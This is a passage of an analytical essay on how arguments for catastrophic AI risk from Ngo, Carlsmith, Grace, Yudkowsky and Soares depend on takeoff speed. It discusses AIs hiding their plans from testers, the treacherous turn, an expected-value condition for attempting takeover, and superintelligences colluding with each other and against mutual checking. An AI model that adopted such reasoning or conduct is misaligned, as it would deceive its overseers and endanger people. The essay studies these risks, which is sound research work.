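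Ngo's gradual disaster could still happen if takeoff were slow, though humanity's odds would be better. A takeoff lasting thirty years would give transparency research time to catch up and governments time to reach an agreement, but they might not use it. AIs that hide their plans would go on hiding them, companies would still want to sell assistants, and people have already had decades to work on the problem Ngo chose as his example of poor coordination. Fast takeoff therefore increases the risk but isn't necessary for the conclusion that misaligned AGIs pose a serious risk of taking control from us. Ngo puts no probabilities on his scenarios, so we can't tell how much a slow takeoff would reduce that risk. He would need fast takeoff to conclude that one AGI will probably take over the world.

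His argument also treats "fast" as relative to how quickly people react, which he made explicit in March 2022 on the AXRP podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether AGI would come all at once or after an obvious build-up. Ngo expected "a noticeable and significant ramp up" but found it hard to say whether it would last more than a couple of years. He cared about how its length compared with the time the machine learning field needs to reach a consensus and change direction, and with the time governments need to notice and act. He thought it pretty plausible that the ramp-up would be shorter than either. He said that people had taken decades to take global warming seriously, and that even the coronavirus had needed months or years to shift their thinking.

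To illustrate how much could happen in a short time, Ngo imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists with their thinking and their computers sped up a thousand times. They would do the equivalent of 500 years of work in six months, though they would find it harder to deal with the outside world. He also did not expect having many AGIs to make people safer, because many of them might well be copies of one system, and if the first were misaligned, the other copies would be too.

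On this measure, a two-year ramp-up counts as fast even if everyone can see it happening and it follows existing trends. Ngo more or less says that the same two years would be much less dangerous if the world could turn its attention to a new threat in a day or two, which is why he wanted people to start preparing in advance.

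## Carlsmith's 2021 report: an argument that assumes no particular takeoff

Ngo avoided dates, but his argument still involved pace because he judged the speed of a takeoff by how quickly the world could react to it. Seven months after his report appeared, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to make the whole case without any assumption about pace. Carlsmith thought Ngo's report was the existing analysis closest to his own, but he broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. This lets readers see where takeoff speed would enter the argument and roughly how much it would matter.

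### The six premises

The argument is about systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. An APS system beats the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, engineering, political strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to represent what it would gain from power over people. It doesn't have to beat people at everything, so it needn't be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

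The premises concern what happens by 2070. Carlsmith chose the date to remind readers that they or their children could live to see the result. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| | Premise | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
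| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
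| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives premise 3 a probability of only 40 per cent, partly because he sets a fairly low bar for safety. A system passes if it wouldn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, even if it would in others. Developers could therefore make a system safe by limiting its abilities or controlling its surroundings, as well as by getting its goals right. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless the system deceives its testers.

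He doubts premise 4 mainly because he expects people to see a good number of warning shots before any failure gets that large, and because trillion-dollar mistakes are ones that companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid. His doubt about premise 5 is that a trillion dollars is a long way from the end of human control. It is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and one estimate he cites puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. Societies have therefore recently come through something much more expensive than premise 4 requires. (A virus doesn't plan against the people trying to contain it, though, and Carlsmith's worry is that these systems would.)

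Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith reports as about 5. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that involve power-seeking AI but don't fit every premise. He cautioned readers against putting much weight on the numbers. When he used the lowest and highest values he found reasonable, the result ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent. His note about the change gives only the new total, so it doesn't show whether he had come to expect a faster takeoff.

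### Leaving the takeoff open

Carlsmith discusses takeoff under premise 5, where he asks whether people would manage to correct AI systems that had started to seek power. He defines takeoff loosely, as the passage from some level of AI ability to a much higher and riskier one, and distinguishes five kinds, from fast takeoff to recursive self-improvement. He thinks all five could make an important difference, but that serious risks could arise without them, and he assumes none of them. In his experience, some people assume that the risk requires some combination of the five, perhaps because earlier writers emphasized them.

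In a footnote, Carlsmith also answers the charge that the case for AI risk had shifted since Bostrom's book. He says that for him and others he knew, the basic idea had stayed much the same, namely that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were bad, might have reasons to disempower people. He says that, unlike some, he doesn't treat a discontinuous or concentrated takeoff as essential to this idea. The footnote is good evidence of why Carlsmith worried, but weaker evidence about the older texts, since Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the plausible default depended on one project finishing its takeoff well ahead of its rivals.

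Carlsmith assumes no particular takeoff, so he needs another explanation of how humans could lose. His explanation counts harm to humanity in aggregate and, like Christiano's, doesn't need one AI to dominate the world. Premise 5 requires only that humans permanently lose power, which many systems of similar ability could bring about while competing with one another. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to the world even though no single person or institution rules it.

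He then states two conditions that he thinks would leave humans in a tenuous position whatever the takeoff had been like. Nearly all the most capable APS systems would have to be seeking power in ways nobody intended, and those systems would have to drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. If both conditions hold, it hardly matters whether they took two years or forty to come about. But a forty-year takeoff gives people far more chances to prevent either one. Carlsmith can therefore describe the danger without assuming a takeoff speed, but whether he can estimate its probability without assuming one depends on how much people would do with the extra time.

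### Why warning shots might not be enough

Garfinkel had argued that if progress is gradual, people should notice misaligned AI well before it becomes catastrophic. Carlsmith agrees that warning shots are likely, because weak systems are easier to correct and worse at foreseeing that they will be corrected. He says warning shots should get us very worried, and that earlier ones are better than later ones. But he gives three reasons why they might not prevent a catastrophe even if takeoff is slow.

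Developers may notice a problem and still fail to solve it. If they penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and it may learn which lies those are from the training itself.

More capable systems will also produce fewer warning shots, whether or not anyone has made them safer. They can better predict which attempts to gain power people would catch, so they make fewer failed attempts. Observers may then be falsely reassured, as in Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn. Carlsmith also shares Ngo's worry that AIs may learn to hide treachery almost as soon as they can conceive of it, which he notes could happen even if AI capabilities in general grow gradually.

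Finally, some people would use risky systems anyway, because they might think the risk lower than others do or accept it for profit, military advantage or quick social benefits. Carlsmith finds it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably cautious developers will know that certain systems would seek power in realistic circumstances, and that other people will still use those systems. The cautious developers then fall behind unless they do the same. Any method of making AI safe that is expensive or reduces performance (an "alignment tax") puts them at a disadvantage.

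Carlsmith uses a story about chimpanzees to show how strong the temptation might be. Scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people, confine them to a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimps can design vaccines and clean energy technology and will do so for the right rewards, but they don't care about people and would take power if that got them more food. Carlsmith thinks it would become increasingly hard not to use them. If a pandemic broke out, people would want the vaccine. A candidate who refused the chimps' advice would lose to one who took it. Even if the chimps cooperated sincerely at first, each new use would put them in situations where they would gain more by seizing power.

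Extra time helps with some of these problems much more than others. It clearly helps researchers who have recognised a problem but not yet solved it. It helps less with AIs that have learned to hide their aims, because they would keep behaving well while people watched them, though people could use the time to build better tools for looking inside them. It may not help with reckless competitors unless governments use it to restrain them.

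For the political part, Carlsmith, like Ngo, points to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the subject reached high levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but in 2021 the problem was still getting worse. He concedes that an AI disaster might be more sudden, more direct and easier to blame on someone. This is a large concession, because those features make governments act. Some of them are present in his own examples of successful restraint. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps too far, and in 1950 he would have expected the world to have more nuclear weapons by 2021 than it did. Societies have also mostly refused to clone people, which he attributes to ethical rather than technical reasons. The historical record therefore shows only that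 people sometimes ignore warnings.

### Where speed comes back in

Carlsmith expects the world to adapt. After a bad incident, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws, and a frightening enough failure might lead to a worldwide ban that would previously have seemed impossible. He thinks such corrections could well be enough to avert catastrophe, particularly if AI improves fairly gradually.

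Carlsmith says that a very rapid escalation in AI capabilities is one of the main ways efforts to correct AI failures could break down. This could happen, for example, because AI does more and more of the work of developing AI, though he calls the plausibility of such an escalation a very open question. It would leave less time to learn from failures and fix them, and would cause more general upheaval while people tried. It might also turn a small lead in calendar time into a large advantage in ability, the mechanism Bostrom had relied on. In the section on probabilities, Carlsmith links the speed of escalation to premise 5, saying it is no foregone conclusion, "especially in slower take-off scenarios", that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the loss of human control.

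The 40 per cent he gives premise 5 must therefore average over faster and slower takeoffs, but he doesn't give a figure for each. If he thought fast and slow takeoffs equally likely, 40 per cent could be the average of 60 per cent in a fast takeoff and 20 per cent in a slow one, or of 80 per cent and zero. The premise 4 figure would also vary with takeoff speed, since he expects people to respond to warning shots and a fast takeoff leaves less time to do it. The table below shows how much this could matter, with premises 1, 2, 3 and 6 held at his values. The first row is Carlsmith's, and the other figures for premises 4 and 5 are invented for illustration.

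| Assumption | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Risk by 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith's own figures | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Fast takeoff affects only premise 5 | 65% | 80% | 10.3% |
| Slow takeoff affects only premise 5 | 65% | 20% | 2.6% |
| Fast takeoff affects both premises | 85% | 80% | 13.4% |
| Slow takeoff affects both premises | 45% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Warning and correction always fail | 100% | 100% | 19.8% |

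On these numbers takeoff speed matters a lot. A fast takeoff doubles the risk if it affects only premise 5, and the gap between fast and slow is more than sevenfold when it affects both. But speed can't turn Carlsmith's argument into a prediction of near-certain doom, because even if every warning and every correction failed, the total would stay just under 20 per cent. Most of the remaining 80 per cent comes from his doubts about whether anyone will build APS systems by 2070 and whether making them safe is so hard. (Speed could affect that last doubt too, because researchers would have less time to work on safety and developers might take more chances when the world is changing quickly.)

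Under the removal test, a fast takeoff is a demoted premise in Carlsmith's argument. He concludes that there is a "disturbingly substantive" risk that people alive today will see AI permanently disempower humanity. Removing the chance of a fast takeoff might cut that risk by half or two-thirds, to about one chance in forty or fifty. Some people would no longer call that disturbing, but most would refuse to board an aeroplane with the same chance of crashing.

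The 2070 deadline makes a slow takeoff look somewhat safer than it is. If people first build APS systems in 2055 and gradually lose control of them over the next twenty-five years, the catastrophe comes in 2080 and Carlsmith's estimate doesn't count it. He says later dates would raise his numbers, and the main arguments don't depend on the date. So if slow takeoff lowers the probability of premise 5, part of the reduction is there because slow takeoff only delays some catastrophes past 2070. That delay matters less to someone who cares about the long-term future than to someone forecasting the next fifty years.

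### Easy takeovers and hard ones

An argument that doesn't assume a fast takeoff can still depend on something a fast takeoff makes more likely, such as AI so far ahead of everyone else that nobody could resist it. Carlsmith came to think that the classic arguments, in Bostrom's book and much of Yudkowsky's writing, do depend on this. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith 2024) describes three conditions an AI must meet to attempt a takeover rationally. It has to be able to make plans, follow them and think of takeover as an option. It has to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to be worthwhile. And its incentives have to favour the attempt over its best peaceful alternative.

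Its incentives depend on how much it would gain from success, what it would dislike having to do on the way, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, and how good the peaceful option is. Let *S* be the value of success to the AI after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the route, *F* the value of failure, *B* the value of the best peaceful option and *p* the chance of success. An AI that maximizes expected value attempts takeover if

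*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*

and the lowest chance of success it will accept is (*B* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

Bostrom's book describes an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can check, again and again, that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI values making the paperclip at 100, making it and checking exhaustively at 101, and a failed takeover, in which people destroy both the AI and the paperclip, at 0. The AI should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.01 per cent. It would take over for a gain of one unit if success were certain, but even a 1 per cent chance of failure should deter it. If it instead valued success at 1,000, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

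When a takeover is nearly certain to succeed, the details of an AI's goals hardly matter. Almost any long-term goal gives it some reason to want more control, and it needn't worry about failing. An AI trained not to lie or kill can probably still find a route to power that its inhibitions don't cover if it has a great many to choose from. Carlsmith accepts that the situation is extremely scary if AIs really will be this capable. But the conclusion is much less clear if success is uncertain or the routes are few. Fairly crude training against lying and doing harm might then block the remaining routes, and the AI's willingness to risk failure starts to matter.

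Carlsmith wrote that high-level arguments for AI risk rarely look closely at the trade-offs an AI faces before it is arbitrarily powerful, and he called his own 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of this. He added that he had an AI's costs and benefits in mind when he wrote it. The fault seems to lie mostly in premises 3 and 4. In a slow takeoff, AIs spend longer at capability levels where a bid for power might succeed but might well fail, and the report has too little on how they would behave at those levels.

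Commenters under the post disagreed about this. One argued that war wastes resources, that an AI could sell its labour and buy as many paperclips as it liked, and that other AIs with something to lose would fight any attempt at conquest. Any large war would then probably be between mixed groups of humans and AIs. This commenter thinks *B* is high and *p* is low. Another expected AIs to share almost none of our values, and so to place almost no value on the peaceful option. With *B* close to zero, and failure no worse than doing nothing, even a poor chance of success would justify the attempt. A third pointed out that a takeover needn't be violent, since AIs might win by persuasion or lobbying. The disagreement depends on what training does to an AI's goals, and takeoff speed affects it only by determining how long people have to find out.

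The 2021 argument depends on AI eventually becoming very powerful, though it doesn't assume that one system could take over easily. Premise 1 defines advanced capability by the tasks that bring power "in today's world", whereas premise 5 depends on who has power when the systems arrive. As with Bostrom's takeover scenario, a slow takeoff would give defenders time to catch up, and Carlsmith expected some of them to use AI that does what people want. Humans would still lose only if the untrustworthy AIs together outgrew the defences, as his two conditions require.

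Carlsmith is more optimistic about avoiding a world in which one AI could take over by itself than about avoiding one in which several AIs with different values could do it by coordinating. He admits that writers have given the second case much less attention. A slow takeoff removes much of the danger from a lone AI but leaves the danger from AIs that coordinate.

### Grace's two routes

A year after Carlsmith's report, Grace (2022) restated the case for existential risk to list its weak points. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* reduces the argument to three claims: superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, their goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

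Her third claim includes both a rapid and a gradual alternative. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity rapidly, because it can already invent terrible things or becomes able to through an intelligence explosion. Or it might gradually come to control the future, because its greater intelligence lets it accumulate more power and resources than humans do. Only one of these needs to be true, so someone who rules out a rapid takeoff can still accept the whole argument if the gradual alternative is sound on its own. Carlsmith combines both possibilities in premise 5, so his readers can't easily tell how much each contributes to the 40 per cent.

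Grace doubts both. She finds rapid destruction unlikely on its face because nothing has ever caused it before, and she repeats that a feedback loop can run at any speed. She also thinks people confuse what a clever individual can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people alive, working on it. She therefore wouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to build better weapons than a hundred thousand people working together. A very large number of such AIs might, but that would depend on how much thinking they do in total.

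She treats that quantity as a separate weak point. AI systems that together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann probably can't take over, but systems that amount to a million human civilisations probably can. If AI begins as a tiny share of the world's thinking and becomes most of it only after several decades, humanity will by then have had long experience of dealing with its attempts to grab power, and a slow attempt should be easier to handle.

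The gradual route has other obstacles. AI systems may not own anything, vote or receive wages, so the money they make would go to their owners. People may also refuse to give important work to systems whose motives they can't check, especially where a person with a less independent AI tool could do it almost as well. Intelligence alone doesn't reliably bring power either, since a clever person today has roughly the same technology as everyone else.

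Carlsmith partly answers Grace with his chimpanzee example. People may give AI systems power without ever giving them rights, because using them for more and more things is profitable, and the owners' money doesn't protect anyone if the systems run the banks. His point about undetected failures also weakens Grace's hope that experience will teach people to cope. People can learn from AI power grabs only if AIs attempt some and fail, and an AI that can foresee failure may go on behaving well long after deployment. Still, Grace seems right that the gradual route needs its own evidence, since it doesn't follow from the case for the rapid one and its pace is an empirical matter.

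Grace's most provocative test is to replace AI with corporations in the argument. Corporations pursue goals that aren't quite ours and can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future from humanity, but people don't generally regard them as an existential threat. Carlsmith's report contains the obvious answer that corporations are made of humans, who limit what corporations can do and bring human values to them. Grace anticipates this and asks that the argument include whatever distinguishes AI from corporations. Carlsmith's argument includes part of this, since APS systems outperform the best humans at particular tasks, but it is still hard to say how much human staff constrain corporations.

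Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Carlsmith's figures are consistent with both conclusions. Neither needed a fast takeoff to be worried, and it is hard to see how either could have become nearly certain of catastrophe without assuming one or having some other strong reason to think people would fail to use the time they had.

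### How much time safety needs

In 2025 Carlsmith began a series of essays, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which centres on a more extreme danger than the one in his 2021 premises. In the essays, superintelligent agents acting on their own become the dominant actors on the planet, and humans end up sidelined or dead. This happens because bad behaviour "goes uncorrected at scale" while many developers race to build more capable systems. Takeoff speed is still not part of the definition, but it affects both correction and racing.

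Carlsmith addressed pace directly in March 2026 in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic. He starts from the fact that safety research takes time. He argues that if people don't have enough time at each stage of development to make sure the next generation of AIs won't destroy humanity, then humanity will be destroyed. AI systems can do much of the safety research faster than people, but he thinks it still matters how long they have. On this view, a takeoff is too fast when safety work can't keep up with it. One year may be enough if safety is easy, while thirty may not be if it is very hard.

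Carlsmith also estimated how much a year's delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, causes an existential catastrophe. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, the delay must cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which danger one counts. He thought this would be easy to achieve for a few years, but perhaps not for decades, because researchers would make the easiest improvements first. The same reasoning suggests that stretching takeoff from one year to five would reduce the risk much more than stretching it from twenty to twenty-four. At 0.1 per cent a year, the existential risk from sources other than AI adds up to about 5 per cent by 2070, which equals his original 2021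 estimate for AI and is about twice the illustrative 2.6 per cent for a slow takeoff.

A government or company can't simply choose a slow takeoff, however. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developers paused, a rival with a tenth of their computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress by reducing the money and computers available for research, but AI that does AI research could speed it up. If the halving time fell to four months, the rival with a tenth of the computing power could catch up in about thirteen months.

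The same essay qualifies his earlier pessimism about competition. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith offers an example in which that isn't so. If your country rushes to build superintelligence and the other doesn't, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10 per cent, and the resulting world is a compromise between the one you would have made and the one your rival would have made. If your preferred world is worth 1 and extinction 0, rushing is worth 0.5, and holding back is better when the compromise is worth more than about 0.56. A compromise worth the average of the two worlds meets that threshold unless you think a world run by your rival is worth less than about a ninth of one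 run by you.

In such a game, two countries will hold back if each expects the other to, but both may rush if each expects the other to rush, even though both would have preferred to wait. Carlsmith compares it to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together but each will settle for a hare if the others seem likely to leave. Much also depends on whether both countries take the danger seriously, because a government that doesn't believe in the risk from AI has no reason to hold back, whatever the others do.

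## Yudkowsky's list of lethalities (2022): sudden capability gains and one critical try

Carlsmith put the risk at 5 per cent and later at more than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky thought catastrophe almost certain, and in June 2022 he gave his reasons in 43 numbered items in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He called it a poorly organized list of rants, which he published because he had failed to write something tidier. Nearly all of it is about why people won't solve alignment in time, because he assumed his readers already accepted orthogonality and instrumental convergence. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has since published an edited version that briefly explains both ideas.

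Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carried out some decisive engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks people aren't on course to manage even that. He thinks the problem is soluble, and that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. Without that textbook, he argues, they can't learn what it would contain by the usual method of failing repeatedly, because one of the failures would kill them.

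Nine months before the list, Yudkowsky told Christiano that everyone would still die in a slow takeoff. The list is the best place to check whether his reasons support that claim.

### Gains without self-improvement

None of the 43 items uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", though the idea comes up in a few places. In item 3 Yudkowsky gives five examples of AIs so dangerous that one failure would be fatal, and in two of them the AI improves itself or builds something smarter than itself. The other three can already design nanotechnology (molecule-scale machines) or manipulate people. His evidence that AI abilities may grow quickly is the evolution of human intelligence and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go without studying human games. Neither early humans nor AlphaZero redesigned their own minds. Yudkowsky therefore argues from rapid gains by other routes, and treats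 self-improvement as one more thing a dangerous AI might do.

Yudkowsky later acknowledged that most of his case in 2008 had been about self-improvement. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, quotes his claim at the time that some AI would probably make a local leap in ability over weeks or hours.

Yudkowsky (2017), *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, explained what had changed his mind. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, started with no human games, ran on four specialized chips, and reached superhuman strength after three days of playing itself. It did better without any of the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being too strong for a contest to be worth holding. None of them had improved its own design, and Yudkowsky concluded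 that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

Go is a closed game in which a program can generate all the experience it needs, as Yudkowsky admitted. Christiano's point that few people had invested in Go also applies. In September 2021 Yudkowsky himself said that the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff was that AlphaGo, the earlier program, had lost one of its games against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo was about to surpass human players, but for a short while it was still close enough to lose to one.

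Yudkowsky's several long conversations that month show how much he had widened his account of how rapid gains might happen. In a chat with anonymous questioners, he said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a design could produce general abilities and how fast such systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine developers scaling a system to somewhat above human level without any of the old tricks, so that rapid gains might come well before a foom. Contrary to his older view, he concluded that AI might stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, though he added that it wasn't clear this would help. He still thought that an AI well beyond people in every respect would tend to foom, and suspected that he would do so himself if he could copy and edit his own mind.

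In their recorded exchange, Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on whether his 2008 argument had been a mistake, complaining that he had put too much weight on one powerful idea and too little on how messily such ideas work out in practice. Yudkowsky answered that the idea was right but that something else had happened first. He said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how AI would go much further once it was good enough, not how it would reach human-level generality. He had missed that someone could use ten thousand chips on a problem and make progress.

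Ngo replied that any forecast based on an idea depends on the unstated premise that nothing else will make the idea less relevant. If that premise is false, the forecast is wrong even though the idea is sound. Yudkowsky agreed, and the point also applies to his list, since a prediction of near-certain catastrophe depends on no surprise making things easier. He calls such surprises miracles, and told Ngo he put the chance of one saving us below 10 per cent, largely because people seemed too unprepared to take advantage of it.

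Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, then tried to separate the stages of a sudden jump. He and Yudkowsky settled on a slide, an edge and a fall. During the slide, developers get rapid gains by adding computing power or training time. At the edge, the AI becomes able to improve itself to superintelligence, and the fall follows. Yudkowsky thought the slide might take months or even a couple of years, and he didn't expect the fall to take years. He was confident that an AI that slid far enough would go over the edge, but his model did not determine how fast it would slide. A two-year slide is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's ranges, so by 2021 Yudkowsky's claim of extreme speed covered only the last stage.

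### No ceiling, and no visible war

In item 1, Yudkowsky uses AlphaZero to argue against the hope that AI will reach human ability and then struggle to improve because it can no longer learn from people. He also argues that an AI could learn from much less evidence than we need. Each bit of information can eliminate at most half of the probability assigned to the remaining hypotheses, so twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. People need far more evidence than that to settle most questions, so there is a lot of room to improve on human learning.

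The item ends with the remark that things don't naturally happen at a pace that makes it easy for people to react. This removes a reason for reassurance without forecasting how fast AI will improve. Someone who expected AI to take fifteen years to go from human level to superintelligence could accept every sentence of the item.

Item 2 contains the list's best-known scenario. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds self-copying machines. These spread through the atmosphere and into people's blood, then kill everyone in the same second. The attack is fast, but it does not depend on a fast takeoff, since an AI that had taken twenty years to become capable enough could carry it out just as quickly.

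Yudkowsky told Tallinn that people would see no sign of the attack beforehand. An AI that cared about winning would wait while its chance of success rose from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9999, and would act only when further delay would do it more harm than good. From its own point of view, it might prepare for the equivalent of millions of years. People would live normally for a week, unaware that they were already doomed.

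A slow takeoff weakens this scenario in one way, because protein companies could have spent fifteen years using good AI to check their orders. Yudkowsky allows for rival AIs, but he doesn't expect them to protect humanity. In item 34 he says that a world of twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally end with the twenty cooperating with each other and leaving humans out. In item 35 he adds that people can't rely on one AI to check another's work, because the two could agree to share the proceeds. If this is right, his argument doesn't need a concentrated takeoff, unlike Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default and Yudkowsky's own position in 2008. But the two items are about superintelligences that can reason about each other's code, so they offer much less reason to expect such deals among AIs of roughly human ability, and a slow takeoff would give defenders years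 to use those AIs.

### One try and a time limit

Yudkowsky says in item 3 that most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the first critical try. People can learn plenty from weaker systems beforehand, but a failure on that try would kill everyone, so no one could learn from it. In item 10 he adds that developers can't train an AI to be safe by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards. They have to train it where its mistakes are harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where mistakes are lethal.

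Item 4 adds a separate constraint, a time limit. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and researchers keep publishing better methods. If the leading developers all hold back, they only postpone the deadline. He remarks that either constraint would be terrifying by itself, whether people had limited time but unlimited safe retries, or unlimited time but a single try.

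That remark shows that the argument about the first critical try does not depend on takeoff speed. It requires only that failure be irreversible, since Yudkowsky thinks having a single try would be terribly dangerous even with unlimited time to prepare. The deadline does depend on how fast rivals catch up, which they would do even if the leader's AI stopped improving.

The deadline leads Yudkowsky to the idea of a pivotal act, an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In his first conversation with Ngo, he thought that in the best case there would be between three months and two years in which only a few developers had AGI and could choose not to push it to dangerous levels. During that time, one of them would have to use its AI for something like melting all the world's GPUs (the chips that run AI). He uses this example to show how much power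 the act would require and says he isn't proposing it. In item 7 he argues that no AI too weak to be dangerous could do anything that decisive.

The pivotal act looks much less necessary in a slow takeoff. A commenter under the list argued that many researchers hadn't discussed such acts because they expected no sudden leader, plenty of early evidence of misalignment and perhaps some smaller disasters first. In that world, the work of a pivotal act would be spread over years of keeping careful projects ahead and catching failures early. Yudkowsky argues that restraint by the careful doesn't stop the careless, and he repeatedly names Facebook's AI laboratory as the one that might destroy the world six months later. Christiano and Carlsmith also make this point about competition, but without needing to assume a short window.

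### When the problems show up

A single try is harder the less people can learn beforehand. In items 12 to 14, Yudkowsky argues that they will learn less than they hope, because some problems appear only in very capable systems or come back after a patch has seemed to fix them. His example is an AI that deceives its developers by making its behaviour look better than it is. He says that if we knew nothing else, we might guess that this problem is about average in how early it appears. About half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would then first appear after AIs had begun to deceive their developers.

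Yudkowsky thinks some problems could appear even later, such as when an AI first seriously considers killing its makers, which happens when it expects to succeed. Researchers can give a weak system a similar choice in a toy setting and train it to choose well, but he expects that training to fail in a system that thinks very differently.

A slow takeoff would give people longer to fix the problems that appear before the first critical try, but it wouldn't change which problems those are. Ten extra years could make a great difference if most of the important problems appear early, but if the fatal ones appear only when an AI can win, people would spend most of that time fixing the wrong things. Nobody can know in advance what share will appear early, and Yudkowsky's "half" is a guess made by assuming ignorance.

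Item 15 is the only one that depends directly on a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky writes that fast capability gains "seem likely" and may, at about the same time, break many of the properties that keep an AI safe. Suppose a laboratory can repair one broken property a month. If ten break over a year, it can keep up. If all ten break in the same month, nine will still be broken at the end of it, and the AI will be much more capable.

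His evidence is human history. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time people behaved more or less accordingly. Then, about 40,000 years into what he calls a 50,000-year takeoff, culture and technology began to change quickly, and people eventually invented contraception. Fifty thousand years is only about two thousand generations, so the change was too sudden for evolution to adjust our desires in time. What counts as fast depends on the speed of the process that makes corrections. For AI, that process includes developers who retrain their systems every few months, so they might have time to respond to a change that took several years. Item 15 therefore depends on gains too fast for developers to correct, which a ten-year takeoff probably wouldn't bring.

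### The sharp left turn

In July 2022 Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, developed the same idea in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities generalize far beyond its training, so that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. At the same time, he expects, its good behaviour will prove shallow and fail to generalize. He calls this the sharp left turn.

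The central claim, which items 21 and 22 of Yudkowsky's list argue for, is that capabilities generalize further than alignment does. The same general way of reasoning works on many different problems, so an AI that finds it becomes good at many things. Training also corrects false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour during training. An AI sales assistant might help customers because it wants them to be better off or because it wants high ratings, and training can't distinguish these goals as long as they lead to the same answers. Once the assistant can falsify the ratings, the two goals lead to different behaviour, and an assistant that wants high ratings will be good at falsifying them.

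MIRI's index of its late-2021 conversations shows that Yudkowsky and the researcher Rohin Shah had already discussed why alignment generalizes less readily than capabilities. Soares said that recursive self-improvement was one way an AI could take a "sharp left turn", but not the one he was talking about. He pointed out that humans had far surpassed other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds.

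The sharp left turn combines a claim about generalization with a claim about timing, and only the timing claim depends on speed. An AI's abilities could outgrow its good behaviour over ten years as well as over ten days. But if abilities spread from field to field over several years, good behaviour would presumably fail field by field too, and developers would see it fail in bookkeeping before it failed in bioengineering. Some later writers keep the name but drop the suddenness. On one such reading, the turn comes when AIs begin open-ended learning by themselves, as people did when they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains, and it needn't happen overnight.

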